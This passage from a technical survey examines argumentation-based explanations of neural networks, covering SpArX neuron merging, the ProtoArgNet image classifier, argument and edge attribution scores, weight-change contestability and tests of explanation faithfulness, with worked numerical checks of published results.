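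| 20 × 100 | 0.0131 | 0.0104 | 0.4342 | 0.4084 |
| 20 × 200 | 0.0014 | 0.0009 | 0.3694 | 0.3607 |
| 20 × 500 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | 0.2621 | 0.2604 |

Structural unfaithfulness falls in all nine networks, by 0.2% to 9%. Input-output unfaithfulness falls in six and stays the same in three, although the text says that both measures improve in every case. The text also overstates two improvements by dividing the change by the new value instead of the old one. It describes the fall from 0.0131 to 0.0104 as a 26% improvement, but the reduction is 21%. For local explanations with 10 layers of 100 neurons, it describes a fall from 0.0079 to 0.0044 as a 79% improvement, but the reduction is 44%. The text doesn't mention the largest relative gain in the table above, a 59% reduction for 10 layers of 100 neurons.

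The local results are more mixed. Structural unfaithfulness rises from 0.5459 to 0.5517 with 20 layers of 100 neurons, and from 0.1350 to 0.1351 with 10 layers of 500. This may be because SpArX's local formula already uses the merged network's activations to set the weights, which leaves less error for the new clusters to prevent. The tables give one figure per network with no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell whether differences of 1% or less in either direction are meaningful.

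The absolute values are also hard to interpret. If 0.4342 were the sum in the definition, over 569 samples and 2,000 hidden neurons, the typical error per neuron would be about 0.0006, which is implausibly small when clusters contain five neurons on average. The figures are probably averages over the samples. That would not affect comparisons within a row, but it means the figures can't be compared with those from other papers.

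The table also shows that compression rate is a poor guide to readability. The errors are smallest for the wide networks, but 80% compression still leaves 100 clusters in a layer of 500 neurons. Five such layers make 500 hidden arguments with 40,000 edges between them, which is too many to read. The smallest graph, from the network with 5 layers of 100 neurons, still has 100 hidden arguments and more than 2,000 edges, and it has by far the largest error on both measures.

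In the network with 20 layers of 100 neurons, structural error jumps at certain layers instead of growing steadily with depth. *ILLC* explains the jumps as a rebound, in which the loss in one layer distorts the input to the next and so makes the next loss larger. Dead neurons, whose activation is close to zero on all inputs, seem to make the jumps worse. Merging dead ReLU neurons with one another is harmless, since the average of two negative sums is still negative. The damage must therefore come from merging a dead neuron with a weakly active one, as in the earlier example where sums of 0.2 and −5 produced a neuron that was off. Setting dead neurons aside before clustering would be an easy way to test this.

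### ProtoArgNet: building a classifier with merging in mind

SpArX explains only multilayer perceptrons that have already been trained. In *ProtoArgNet*, Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2025) instead trained an image classifier whose upper layers are suitable for merging and whose lowest arguments a person can look at. It is one of a family of prototype-based classifiers, which justify a prediction by matching part of the image to a similar part of a training image.

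An image passes through ProtoArgNet in five steps:

1. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, turns the image into a 7 × 7 grid with a list of numbers at each position.
2. The classifier compares each position with 1,024 learned prototypes, using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. After training, each prototype takes on the values of the closest patch in a training image, so it has a picture.
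3. Each prototype keeps only its best match in the image, and each position keeps only its strongest prototype. At most 49 prototypes therefore remain active.
4. A hidden layer combines the prototypes' maps as an MLP combines numbers. Each of its 400 units computes a weighted sum of whole 7 × 7 maps, adds a bias and applies an activation function.
5. Each class adds up the hidden maps with its own weights. The result is a single map called a super-prototype, and the sum of its 49 values is the score for the class.

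Positive values in a super-prototype support the class and appear in green over the image, while negative values attack it and appear in red. In one test, the researchers coloured the tail black in an image of a Baird's sparrow. The super-prototype for the correct species was green on the head and red on the tail. The test used only one image, but it was a suitable test because the researchers knew in advance which part should count against the class.

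The arguments in the graph are the prototypes' maps, clusters of hidden maps, and the super-prototypes. To merge hidden maps, ProtoArgNet uses SpArX's approach with a new distance, which compares two maps position by position:

$$\delta(i,j)=\sum_{x'}\pi_{x',x}\sqrt{\sum_{h,w}\big(A_i(x')-A_j(x')\big)_{h,w}^2}$$

Here $A_i(x')$ is the map of unit $i$ for a neighbour $x'$ of the image being explained. Unlike the original SpArX, this method clusters units by their behaviour near one input. If the neighbourhood is narrow, two hidden maps can be similar there and still have opposite effects on the class, like $h_1$ and $h_2$. Comparing whole maps reduces this risk somewhat, since two maps have a distance of 0 only if they agree at all 49 positions.

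The activation function, GELU, causes a further difficulty because the exact translation in *SpArX* covers only ReLU and functions that are always increasing. GELU resembles ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative sums, so it is not always increasing. As a result, two different biases can give the same base score, and when a unit's sum is below about −0.75, an extra supporter lowers its activation. Using the bias itself as the base score solves only the first problem.

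### Accuracy, and what merging costs

Ayoobi and colleagues compared ProtoArgNet with eight other prototype-based classifiers on photographs of birds (CUB) and cars, brain scans, and an artificial dataset called SHAPES. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Best rival | ProtoArgNet, 400 hidden maps | ProtoArgNet, merged to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 200 bird species | 83.6 | 85.4 | 85.1 |
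| Cars, 196 classes | 88.9 | 89.3 | 88.8 |
| Brain scans, 4 classes | 98.7 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| SHAPES, 2 classes | 50.6 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

Merging 400 maps into 80 left every figure unchanged, and accuracy began to drop only at 94% compression, with 24 maps left. This is an impressive result for readability but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because two classifiers can have the same accuracy while making different mistakes. The paper doesn't report how often the merged and original versions agree, or either of the unfaithfulness measures. The merged versions also appear to be local explanations, and if they use SpArX's local weights, their outputs will tend to match the original's regardless of the clusters.

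The hidden layer itself adds less than one might expect. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed logistic regression layer, accuracy was 83.5% on CUB and 88.9% on Cars. For cars, then, the simpler classifier, which has no hidden maps to merge, is as accurate as the version with 24 merged maps. On CUB, the merged version is still 1.6 points better. (The paper says the simpler classifier also beats the existing methods, but its own table has one rival slightly ahead on CUB, at 83.6%, and another level on Cars.)

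The most striking result is on SHAPES, where the rival models do no better than guessing. Each image is a 3 × 3 grid of circles, triangles and squares, and the task is to detect whether any row has a triangle at one end and a circle at the other. Ayoobi and colleagues explain that the rival models use only the presence of prototypes, while ProtoArgNet also uses their positions.

That explanation is incomplete. In the published equations, the layers above the prototypes process each position separately and then add up the 49 results. If a single row's score is one number for the left end plus another for the right, the scores of the two correct combinations (triangle-circle and circle-triangle) add up to the same total as the scores of the two incorrect ones (triangle-triangle and circle-circle). This is the XOR problem again, and no threshold on the summed score can accept both correct combinations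 while rejecting both incorrect ones.

Something before the hidden layer must therefore combine the two ends of the row. It could be the third step, which drops the second of two triangles because each prototype keeps only its best match. It could also be ResNet-50, whose upper neurons receive input from most of the image. If ResNet-50 combines the two ends, the argument graph starts after that computation and can't explain it. Testing the simpler classifier on SHAPES would help to show whether the hidden layer matters, but the paper's comparison of simplified versions covers only CUB and Cars.

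### How much there is to read

ProtoArgNet's explanations involve far fewer prototypes than those of competing models. On average, 24.57 prototypes are active for a bird photograph and 8.42 for a car, compared with 95.19 and 70.64 for ProtoPool, the competing model with the fewest. *ProtoArgNet* treats this count as the explanation's cognitive complexity, a different measure from the product of cluster counts in *SpArX*.

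The count leaves out the hidden maps and the edges. With about 25 active prototypes, 24 merged maps and one class, the graph for a bird has 50 arguments and up to 624 edges, or about 12 per argument. That is twice the density at which graphs of this size became mostly unreadable in Yoghourdjian and colleagues' experiment. In practice, the user mainly sees the super-prototype, a map of green and red areas on the image. It is more informative than a Grad-CAM map because it shows attacks and can be traced back to pictures of prototypes, but it leaves out the hidden layer, as flat explanations do.

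In an earlier design, the graph has to cover every class at once, and it stays large even after merging. *Argumentative Interpretable Image Classification* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2024) describes ProtoSpArX, in which an ordinary MLP takes one super-prototype score per class and makes the final decision. Its accuracy was 83.4% on CUB, 89.3% on Cars and 98.4% on an easier version of SHAPES that accepts a triangle only on the left and a circle only on the right. For CUB, the paper reports a graph complexity of 210 after the hidden layer is merged into 10 arguments, counting those 10 and the 200 super-prototypes. Adding the 200 output classes makes 410 arguments, with up to 4,000 edges. Merging can't reduce this much further, because almost all the remaining arguments are inputs and outputs, which SpArX never merges.

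## Scoring arguments and edges instead of drawing the graph

A graph that is too large to read can still be summarised by scoring how much each argument or edge affects the strength of one chosen argument, usually the predicted class. Researchers call the chosen argument the topic argument and the list of scores an attribution explanation. Unlike LIME and SHAP, which score only a model's inputs, these methods also score hidden neurons and connections.

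### Three ways to score an argument

Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, compare the main options:

- *Removal*: delete the argument and its edges, recalculate the graph, and record how far the topic argument's strength had depended on it.
- *Gradient*: take the derivative of the topic argument's strength with respect to the argument's base score.
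- *Shapley value*: add the arguments to the graph one at a time, and average the change this argument makes over all possible orders.

For the example network with a logistic output, whose strength is 0.675, they give these scores:

| Argument | Removal | Gradient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.487 | 0.518 | 0.370 |
| $h_2$ | −0.225 | −0.345 | −0.235 |
| $x_1$ | 0.397 | 0.345 | 0.160 |
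| $x_2$ | −0.216 | −0.604 | −0.121 |
| Total | 0.443 | −0.086 | 0.175 |

To get the gradient for an input, we multiply the weights along each route to the output and add the products. This gives 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−2) = 8 for $x_1$ and (−2) × 3 + 4 × (−2) = −14 for $x_2$. Multiplying these sums by the slopes of the logistic function, 0.197 at the hidden neurons and 0.219 at the output, gives gradients of 0.345 and −0.604. A hidden argument's base score is $\varphi(b)$ rather than the bias $b$, so for its gradient we also divide by the slope of the logistic function at the bias, which is 0.25 here. For $h_1$ that gives 3 × 0.219 × 0.197 / 0.25 = 0.518.

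The gradient requires the least computation of the three, since one backward pass through the graph gives every score. Removal needs a new calculation for each argument. Shapley values need one for every subset of arguments. That is 16 calculations for the example network but about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for the 65-argument graph described earlier, so in practice one has to sample the subsets.

Each method suits a different purpose. Removal shows what would happen without an argument, and the gradient shows how sensitive the output is to small changes. Shapley values divide up the whole difference between the topic argument's strength and its base score, here 0.675 − 0.5 = 0.175. Kampik and colleagues formalized these purposes as principles and found that no method satisfies all of them. They tested five semantics, not including the MLP-based one, but these results follow almost directly from the definitions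 and should hold for it too.

One of their examples shows why no method could satisfy every principle. An argument with strength $x$ strengthens one supporter and two attackers of the topic argument, which then has strength $0.5 - 0.5x(1-x)$. If $x$ is 0.6, the topic argument's strength is 0.38. Removing the first argument would raise this to 0.5, so that argument's removal score is negative. But increasing $x$ to 0.7 would also raise it, to 0.395, so the gradient is positive.

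Scoring an argument by removing it also counts the strength it received from other arguments. In 2019, Delobelle and Villata proposed a variant that cuts the argument's incoming edges before removing it, which lowers the score of $h_1$ from 0.487 to 0.321.

A less obvious weakness of the gradient in neural networks is that its scores can depend on how an input is coded. In the earlier example, recoding the share of a loan repaid as the share still owed changed the base scores. It also changes the gradient scores, from 0.518 to 1.23 for $h_1$ and from −0.345 to −4.88 for $h_2$, so $h_2$ now appears to matter most. Taking the derivative with respect to the bias instead gives the same scores under either coding, 0.129 for $h_1$ and −0.086 for $h_2$.

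### Why relevance and the gradient disagree

Relevance ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$ (5.848 against −5.117), as do removal and Shapley values. The gradient ranks $x_2$ first.

The difference comes from the values of the inputs. A gradient measures the effect per unit of change, while relevance also depends on how many units are present. $x_2$ has the larger effect per unit, but its value is only 0.5. Multiplying each gradient by the input's value gives 0.345 for $x_1$ and −0.302 for $x_2$, which are in the ratio 8 to −7, exactly like the relevances. (The match is exact only because both hidden neurons have the same sum.)

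So both rankings can be right, depending on what the reader wants to know. The input $x_1$ accounts for more of the present output, since setting it to 0 would lower the output by 0.397, while setting $x_2$ to 0 would raise it by only 0.216. But the output is more sensitive to a small error in $x_2$. Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.061, whereas lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.036.

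### Scoring edges

An argument can have both positive and negative effects that its overall score doesn't show. *Explaining Arguments' Strength* (Yin, Potyka and Toni, 2024) gives the example of a film review that supports a famous actor and an influential director but attacks the genre, a point in the film's favour. The review's overall score is positive, so a list of argument scores would not show that it also did some harm, but scores for the edges would.

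Yin and colleagues define an edge's score as its Shapley value, treating edges instead of arguments as the players. The scores add up to the difference between the topic argument's strength and its base score. In one of their graphs, two direct supports score 0.169 each, two attacks on the supporters score −0.032 each, and an attack on the attacker scores 0.031. The total is 0.305, which takes the topic argument from 0.5 to 0.805. The amount of computation again doubles with every extra edge, so they also provide a sampling algorithm.

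Gradients are much cheaper here too. For an edge, the gradient measures how the output changes as the support or attack gets stronger:

| Edge | Type | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1 \to$ output | support | 0.160 |
| $h_2 \to$ output | attack | −0.160 |
| $x_1 \to h_1$ | support | 0.129 |
| $x_2 \to h_1$ | attack | −0.065 |
| $x_1 \to h_2$ | attack | 0.086 |
| $x_2 \to h_2$ | support | −0.043 |

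The attack of $x_1$ on $h_2$ has a positive score because weakening an attacker helps the output.

Shapley values guarantee such sign patterns only if a single path leads from the edge to the topic argument. Yin and colleagues prove that when there are several paths, removing an edge with a positive score may raise the topic argument's strength. In a fully connected network, only the edges into the last hidden layer and the output have a single path. The guarantee therefore covers every edge of the example network but only 136 of the 904 edges in the 65-argument graph.

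### Which weights to change

A score shows a user what mattered, but someone who disagrees with the output may want to know what to change. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* treats this as the problem of finding edge weights that give the topic argument a desired strength. The algorithm estimates each edge's gradient by changing its weight by 0.00001 and recalculating the graph. It then adjusts all the weights to move the strength toward the target, and repeats the process until the strength is within 0.01 of it.

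One round on the 65-argument graph therefore takes more than 900 recalculations. In the tests on generated graphs, the average time reached 12.5 seconds. Backpropagation would compute all the gradients in one pass.

A more serious limitation for neural networks is that the weights must stay between 0 and 1, and a support can't become an attack. The paper proves that the reachable strengths form an unbroken range and shows how to find its ends. The output reaches its maximum strength when every support has weight 1 and every attack has weight 0. In the example network, the minimum is 0.349 and the maximum is 0.675, which happens to be the output's current strength. No permitted change could therefore raise it to 0.8.

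In the paper's own illustration, a user wants to lower a film's strength from 0.827 to 0.3, which breaks this limit. The film's supporters and its one attacker are so weak that, by the paper's theorem, its strength can't fall below about 0.78.

Trained networks often have weights well above 1, so applying the method unchanged means replacing them wholesale. In an example from Peacock and colleagues, the suggested changes include reducing one weight from 12.63 to 0.57 and another from 11.91 to 0.94. Such changes may produce the desired output for one flower, but they hardly correct the classifier.

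Without the limit, much smaller changes would be enough. Raising $h_1$'s output weight from 3 to 3.90 brings the example's output to 0.8, and so does weakening $h_2$'s attack from 2 to 1.10. These two changes have the same effect on this input but not on others. When $x_1$ is 0 and $x_2$ is 1, the first change raises the output from 0.167 to 0.182, while the second raises it to 0.326. Anyone who uses this method to debug a network should therefore check each proposed change on other examples.

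A person refused a loan can't change the weights in the bank's network. CE-QArg, an algorithm by Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024), is more useful to them because it looks for changes in base scores, and in a translated network the base scores of the input arguments are the applicant's own data.

### Why one class rather than another

People who ask why a classifier chose one class often have a particular alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, from September 2026, scores an argument $i$ by subtracting its effect on the alternative $q$ from its effect on the chosen class $p$:

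$$\Phi_{p,q}(i) = \phi_p(i) - \phi_q(i)$$

Here $\phi$ can be any of the three scores above. In the paper's example, an animal has stripes and eats plants. Both features support "zebra". Eating plants also supports "horse", while stripes attack it. With removal scores under the DF-QuAD semantics, stripes score 0.375 for "zebra" over "horse". Eating plants scores −0.125, because it adds 0.125 to the strength of "zebra" but 0.25 to the strength of "horse".

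Calculating contrasts takes little extra computation. A network with 1,000 classes has almost a million ordered pairs of classes, but 1,000 ordinary lists of scores are enough to calculate every contrast by subtraction.

The researchers test the method on a network with a planted bias. In the COMPAS data, they moved 70% of African-American defendants labelled "Low" risk to "Medium", and about 70% of those labelled "Medium" to "High". They then trained a network with 8 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 3 classes. For one African-American defendant whom the network classified as "Medium", race had the smallest gradient score of the eight inputs, −0.0175, but it had the largest, 0.2764, when the scores were for "Medium" rather than "Low".

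This makes sense, because the planted bias pushes people into "Medium" from below and out of it from above, so the two effects nearly cancel in the score for "Medium" alone. Across 141 defendants whose prediction changed from "Medium" to "Low" when only their race changed, the average rank of race improved from 5.16 to 2.62. However, the researchers had selected the defendants for that change, which favours this contrast. An ordinary explanation of "Low" would also have exposed the bias in the first case, since subtraction puts the score of race for that class at −0.294. The contrastive method helps mainly by leading the user to compare the two classes.

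### Do the scores survive merging?

One can also merge similar neurons with SpArX and then score the smaller graph. Peacock and colleagues (2025) tested whether this gives the same scores as scoring the original network. They used four tabular datasets (Iris, Diabetes, Cancer and COMPAS) and networks with one or two hidden layers of logistic neurons. They compared each cluster's score with the average score of the neurons it replaced.

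For arguments, they used gradient scores on networks with 10 to 100 neurons per hidden layer and merged between 10% and 90% of the neurons:

| Dataset | Rank correlation at 10%, 50% and 90% merging | Share of top ten arguments kept |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.907, 0.867, 0.859 | 63%, 64%, 75% |
| Diabetes | 0.995, 0.984, 0.816 | 87%, 71%, 49% |
| Cancer | 0.965, 0.942, 0.824 | 86%, 68%, 47% |
| COMPAS | 0.994, 0.991, 0.926 | 93%, 73%, 53% |

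Merging mostly preserves the order. Across all nine levels of merging, 34 of the 36 correlations are above 0.85, and the two exceptions are both at the 90% level.

For edges, they used sampled Shapley values. These are so expensive that the networks had only 2 to 10 neurons per hidden layer, and the researchers tested four levels of merging, from 20% to 80%:

| Dataset | Rank correlation at 20% and 80% merging | Average change in rank | Share of top ten edges kept |
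|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.844, 0.857 | 30%, 33% | 28%, 39% |
| Diabetes | 0.888, 0.696 | 32%, 32% | 25%, 49% |
| Cancer | 0.695, 0.724 | 33%, 33% | 27%, 28% |
| COMPAS | 0.838, 0.779 | 33%, 29% | 31%, 62% |

Peacock and colleagues conclude that merging preserves argument scores well and edge scores poorly. In most cases, only 25% to 50% of the top ten edges survived. The most important edge stayed in the top ten in 24% to 83% of cases.

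The edge figures for heavy merging are probably even worse than they look, because fewer edges remain to choose from. In a network with 8 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and one output, merging 80% of the hidden neurons leaves 2 clusters and 18 edges, so ten edges picked at random would include 56% of the top ten on average. At 20% merging there are 72 edges, and a random pick would include only 14%. The rise from 25% to 49% for Diabetes may therefore reflect only the shrinking number of edges. The same effect could explain why Iris keeps more of its top arguments as merging increases.

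The correlations and rank changes are also difficult to reconcile. If the change in rank is a percentage of the number of edges, two random orders would differ by about 33%, which is roughly what the table shows. But a Spearman correlation of 0.888 allows an average change of at most 14%. Peacock and colleagues notice this and suggest that the correlation doesn't reflect individual scores. That can't be why, because Spearman's coefficient is calculated from the same ranks. Many tied scores, or a different definition of the percentage, might explain the mismatch.

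Part of the apparent damage may come from averaging. Because SpArX adds up outgoing weights, a cluster's effect should roughly match the sum of its members' effects, not the average. Averaging therefore distorts comparisons between clusters of different sizes, and between clusters and unmerged inputs. For an edge between two clusters, the average divides by both cluster sizes, so the distortion can be greater. Peacock and colleagues propose testing other ways of combining the scores, and testing gradient scores for edges. The second test matters because their two experiments differ in network size and scoring method as well as in whether they score arguments or edges.

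According to a footnote, the argument and edge scores use unweighted graphs. If this means that every weight became 1 or −1, the scores do not describe the trained network. In the example network, $x_1$ and $x_2$ would get gradient scores of 0.116 and −0.116, which would not show that the network is more sensitive to $x_2$.

Peacock and colleagues also tried to use merging to find weight changes faster. They solved the problem on the merged graph, divided each new weight equally among the original edges, and applied the result to the original network. Depending on the dataset and the amount of merging, the output reached the target in only 2% to 21% of cases, but it moved closer to the target in 80% to over 99%.

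The rule for dividing the weights may explain some of the failures. If an input feeds a cluster of two neurons with weight 0.5, each neuron needs an incoming weight of 0.5 to behave like the cluster, but the rule gives each neuron 0.25.

Even an unsuccessful solution can be a better starting point than random weights. For networks with at least 500 edges, starting the search from one reduced the average time on every dataset when merging was at least 40%. At 90% merging, the reduction was between 43% and 87%. With light merging, the extra work could make the search slower. At 20%, the search on Diabetes took more than three times as long as usual. On small networks, the ordinary search was usually faster.

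### What a list of scores gives up

Albini and colleagues objected that LIME and SHAP give flat explanations. The same objection can be made to a list of argument scores, even if the list includes hidden neurons.

A list of scores can stay the same when an attack turns into a support, as a small change to the example network shows. Suppose the weight from $x_1$ to $h_1$ is 3 instead of 2, with a bias of −1, and the weight from $x_1$ to $h_2$ is 0.5 instead of −1, with a bias of −1.5. For the same input, both hidden neurons still have a sum of 1, and the output is still 0.675. The gradient scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are also unchanged, since the routes from $x_1$ now add up to 9 − 1 = 8. The hidden neurons' scores are the same too if one measures them by bias. But $x_1$ used to attack $h_2$ and now supports it, so one of its two routes now lowers the output.

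Edge scores show the difference, because the score for $x_1 \to h_2$ changes from 0.086 to −0.086. They answer the objection well in a small network. But every edge has its own score, so a large network again gives the reader too much to read.

Another reply is to score groups of arguments together. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) extends the contribution functions to sets. In the original example network, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.397 and removing $x_2$ raises it by 0.216. Removing both lowers it by only 0.053, compared with the 0.181 obtained by adding the separate effects. A set score shows this interaction but not the route by which it happens, and each extra argument doubles the number of possible sets.

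The most practical option is to use the scores to decide what to draw. Yin and colleagues make each edge's thickness proportional to its score and show the sign by colour. For a large network, one could draw only the highest-scoring edges and the arguments they connect. Because merging preserved edge rankings poorly, it would be safer to choose those edges by their scores in the original network.

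## Checking an explanation against the network and with users

An argument graph can misdescribe the network even when its labels are consistent and its strengths add up. Albini and colleagues tested DAXs by comparing the explanations of similar inputs and by giving 72 people tasks based on parts of the graphs.

### Deep-fidelity

Albini and colleagues object to the common requirement that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. They argue that a network may reach the same output in a different way, in which case the explanation should differ too. To see whether this happens, they made pairs of similar inputs by translating news articles and film reviews into French and back, adding noise to photographs, and matching COMPAS records that differed in one field. They then kept the pairs whose predicted probabilities differed by less than 5%.

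For each pair they compared the activations $a$ and $a'$ of the hidden stratum, using the relative difference

$$d = \frac{2\sum_i |a'_i - a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i| + \sum_i |a'_i|}.$$

This measure is 0 for identical activations and at most 2, or 200%. The averages ranged from 19.2% to 41.3%, so similar outputs often came from rather different hidden activity. The strengths of the hidden arguments also differed. When the researchers also required the activations to be within 20% of each other, the average difference in strengths shrank by 32.2% to 55.8%. They use the term "deep-fidelity" to mean that explanations are alike when the network reaches similar outputs in a similar way.

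The first result is a good reason not to judge explanations by inputs and outputs alone. The second shows only that the explanations are consistent, because the strengths are calculated from the activations. In the COMPAS network, a hidden argument's strength is $|w_{jo}a_j|$, so when activations become more alike, strengths almost automatically do too. This would happen even if every weight $w_{jo}$ were replaced with a random number.

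The test also doesn't check the attacker and supporter labels, because strengths in a DAX have no sign. In the example network with a linear output, one could wrongly label $h_1$ an attacker of strength 2.193 and $h_2$ a supporter of strength 1.462, and the graph would score as well as the correct one. To test whether a supporter raises the output, one has to change the supporter and run the network again.

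### Switching off a supporter

The obvious check is to take a filter that the graph labels a strong supporter, set its activation to 0 at every position, and see whether the class score falls. Switching off an attacker should make the score rise. No published work on DAXs or nQBAFs appears to include this check.

Some edges are bound to pass this check. Switching off $h_1$ lowers the example's linear output from 0.731 to −1.462, a fall of exactly its strength, 2.193, because that strength is its contribution to the sum. The text classifier's filters also feed the class scores directly, so their edges would pass for the same reason if relevance starts from the score before softmax. The check is more informative for VGG16, where two hidden layers separate the filters from the class, and for edges from inputs to hidden units.

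Setting an input to 0 can reveal mistakes in an explanation. When $x_1$ is 0.49 in the example network, relevance propagation labels it a strong attacker of $h_1$. But setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the activation of $h_1$ from 0.495 to 0.269, so $x_1$ was actually a supporter.

A filter can support a class when measured by the class's score but count against it when measured by its probability, so a report should give both numbers. Suppose a filter adds 1 to the score for "Business" and 3 to the score for a rival class. Removing the filter lowers the "Business" score but raises its probability, because the rival's score falls more.

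The result also depends on how one switches the filter off. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that replacing an activation with zero, with its average or with its value on another input can materially change the outcome. Here is the effect of replacing the activation of $h_1$, which is 0.731:

| Replacement | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.462 | −2.193 |
| 0.5 (average over the four inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1) | 0.038 | −0.693 |
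| 0.881 (value when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$) | 1.180 | +0.449 |

The last row means that $h_1$ supports the output even more strongly on the other input, not that $h_1$ is an attacker. Zero is an odd value for a logistic neuron, which never outputs exactly 0, but a normal one for a ReLU filter.

### What related experiments have found

Researchers outside argumentation have run similar experiments on relevance. Some remove the least relevant filters to make a network smaller. They usually add up each filter's relevance over a small set of images, remove the lowest 5% and recalculate.

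Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), in *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs*, explain why pruning filters by relevance can go wrong. Once removing a filter harms one class, less signal reaches that class's output, so less relevance flows back to the filters that serve it. Those filters drop in the ranking and become the next candidates for removal, which harms the class further. Removing a filter with sizeable relevance can also have little effect on accuracy.

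They remedy this by measuring accuracy after each removal, taking smaller steps when it drops, and finally trying out individual filters. For VGG16, this improved the area under the curve of accuracy against pruning rate by about 15%. Trying a removal therefore gives information that relevance alone doesn't. This is indirect evidence about explanations, though, because pruning removes the weakest filters over many images, while an explanation picks out the strongest filters for one image. The downward spiral also can't occur when explaining an intact network.

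Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) report a more direct test in *RelP*. They gave language models sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and the model had to name the recipient. Activation patching replaces the activation of one part of the model with its value from a second sentence in which the names are swapped, then measures how much the model's preference for the correct name changes. This requires a separate run for every part.

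Relevance patching estimates all these changes from a single backward pass. If a unit has activation $a$ and relevance $R = a\rho$, the estimated effect of changing its activation to $a'$ is $(a' - a)\rho$. Setting $a' = 0$ gives $-R$, so ordinary relevance estimates the effect of switching the unit off, up to sign.

The researchers compared the estimates with the measured effects on 100 pairs of sentences in eight small and medium-sized models. For the outputs of the MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, compared with 0.006 when the same estimate used plain gradients. The improvement was smaller for attention.

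This is strong evidence that relevance can predict the effect of changing hidden activations, but it doesn't carry over directly to existing argument graphs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used special propagation rules for attention, normalisation and activation functions. They note that for linear layers the basic rule is the same as multiplying the gradient by the input. In a ReLU network without biases, this holds for the whole network, so a DAX of such a network uses essentially the gradient method that failed on GPT-2 Large. That method may well do better in a shallow text classifier, but this would need to be tested. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also summed the scores of all the numbers in each layer's output, so the correlation doesn't show that the scores of individual neurons are accurate.

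Their second experiment suggests a check for trimmed graphs. It keeps a selected set of units, fixes all the others at their averages, and calculates

$$\frac{\text{performance with the selection} - \text{performance with everything averaged}}{\text{full performance} - \text{performance with everything averaged}}.$$

A score of 1 means the selection accounts for the full performance. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 100 features accounted for most of the performance on a grammar task, while it took roughly 1,500 individual neurons to account for half. In the example network, with averages over the four inputs used above, a display that keeps only $h_1$ has a score of (0.841 − 0.148)/(0.731 − 0.148) = 1.19. The excess over 1 is a sign that the display left out an attacker.

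### Randomising the weights

Another test keeps the input the same and replaces the trained weights with random ones. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, points out that an explanation that doesn't change is probably generic, because it can't depend on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced the test in 2018, and Sixt and colleagues later used the same idea to criticize relevance propagation.

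*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the test on three image classifiers with 565 photographs. The table gives the rank correlation between the sizes of the pixel scores before and after randomising all convolutional and linear layers, where a value near zero is good.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.020 | not reported |
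| LRP with a stabiliser | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.165 |
| LRP favouring positive contributions | 0.092 | 0.254 | 0.027 |
| LRP treating positive and negative contributions separately | 0.299 | 0.217 | 0.454 |

The method in the third row is the closest to the rule Sukpanichnant and colleagues used on VGG16, and on that network it kept more of the original ranking after randomisation than any other method tested. Albini and colleagues' image explanations rely on Grad-CAM, which did much better. Part of the similarity may come from the photograph rather than a fault in the method. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that some structure of the input survives randomisation and can inflate such scores.

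Versions of relevance propagation (LRP) had the best results on all three networks in a different test, pixel flipping, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the class score drops. The two findings are compatible, since a method can find pixels that matter, such as those on the main object, partly because the object stands out in any network. Pixel flipping also tests only the inputs, not the route through the hidden units that an argument graph adds.

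*Playing the Network Backward* also treats an explanation as a set of paths from the output back to the input, and measures the distance between two sets, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. After randomisation the paths differed almost completely, even where the pixel maps still looked alike. An argument graph that keeps the hidden units might therefore pass a randomisation test that its own pixel map fails. For relevance in VGG16, however, the distance was also 1 between two photographs of the same class in the same trained network, so a high distance there is weak evidence that randomisation had an effect.

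*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) explains a vision transformer through the contributions of image parts and pairs of parts, and its explanations clearly pass a randomisation test. When the researchers randomised the patterns the network had learned for each class, the rank correlation fell from 1 to 0 on photographs of birds and of aircraft, and accuracy on the birds fell from 92.0% to 1.5%. The contributions also add up to the class score within 0.000015 on all 5,794 bird photographs. Relevance can add up to the class score too, so the randomisation result is stronger evidence.

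Ayoobi and colleagues object that the faithfulness of argument graphs built from relevance is "difficult to ascertain" because these graphs approximate the network. The objection is fair because, unlike a merged network, such a graph can't be run on new inputs to measure its unfaithfulness. The experiments above also don't show whether these graphs are faithful in general, since the results vary with the propagation rule and the network. But faithfulness can still be tested by switching off filters in the network. Testing the ten strongest filters in a VGG16 graph one at a time would take eleven runs, including one with no filters switched off.

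### What the DAX participants did

Albini and colleagues recruited their 72 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Fewer than 12% reported expertise in machine learning. The researchers used the news classifier, which has four topics, and only articles for which its confidence was above 95%. There were five tasks:

| Participants saw | They chose | Success rate | By chance |
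|---|---|---|---|
| A filter's word cloud | The topic it fits | over 97% | 25% or more |
| A word cloud and four phrases | The phrase that matches the cloud | 65.5% | 25% |
| Word clouds of the strongest supporter and attacker | The topic they would predict | over 80% | 25% |
| Phrases that activated a filter, without its cloud | The topic they fit | over 96% | 25% or more |
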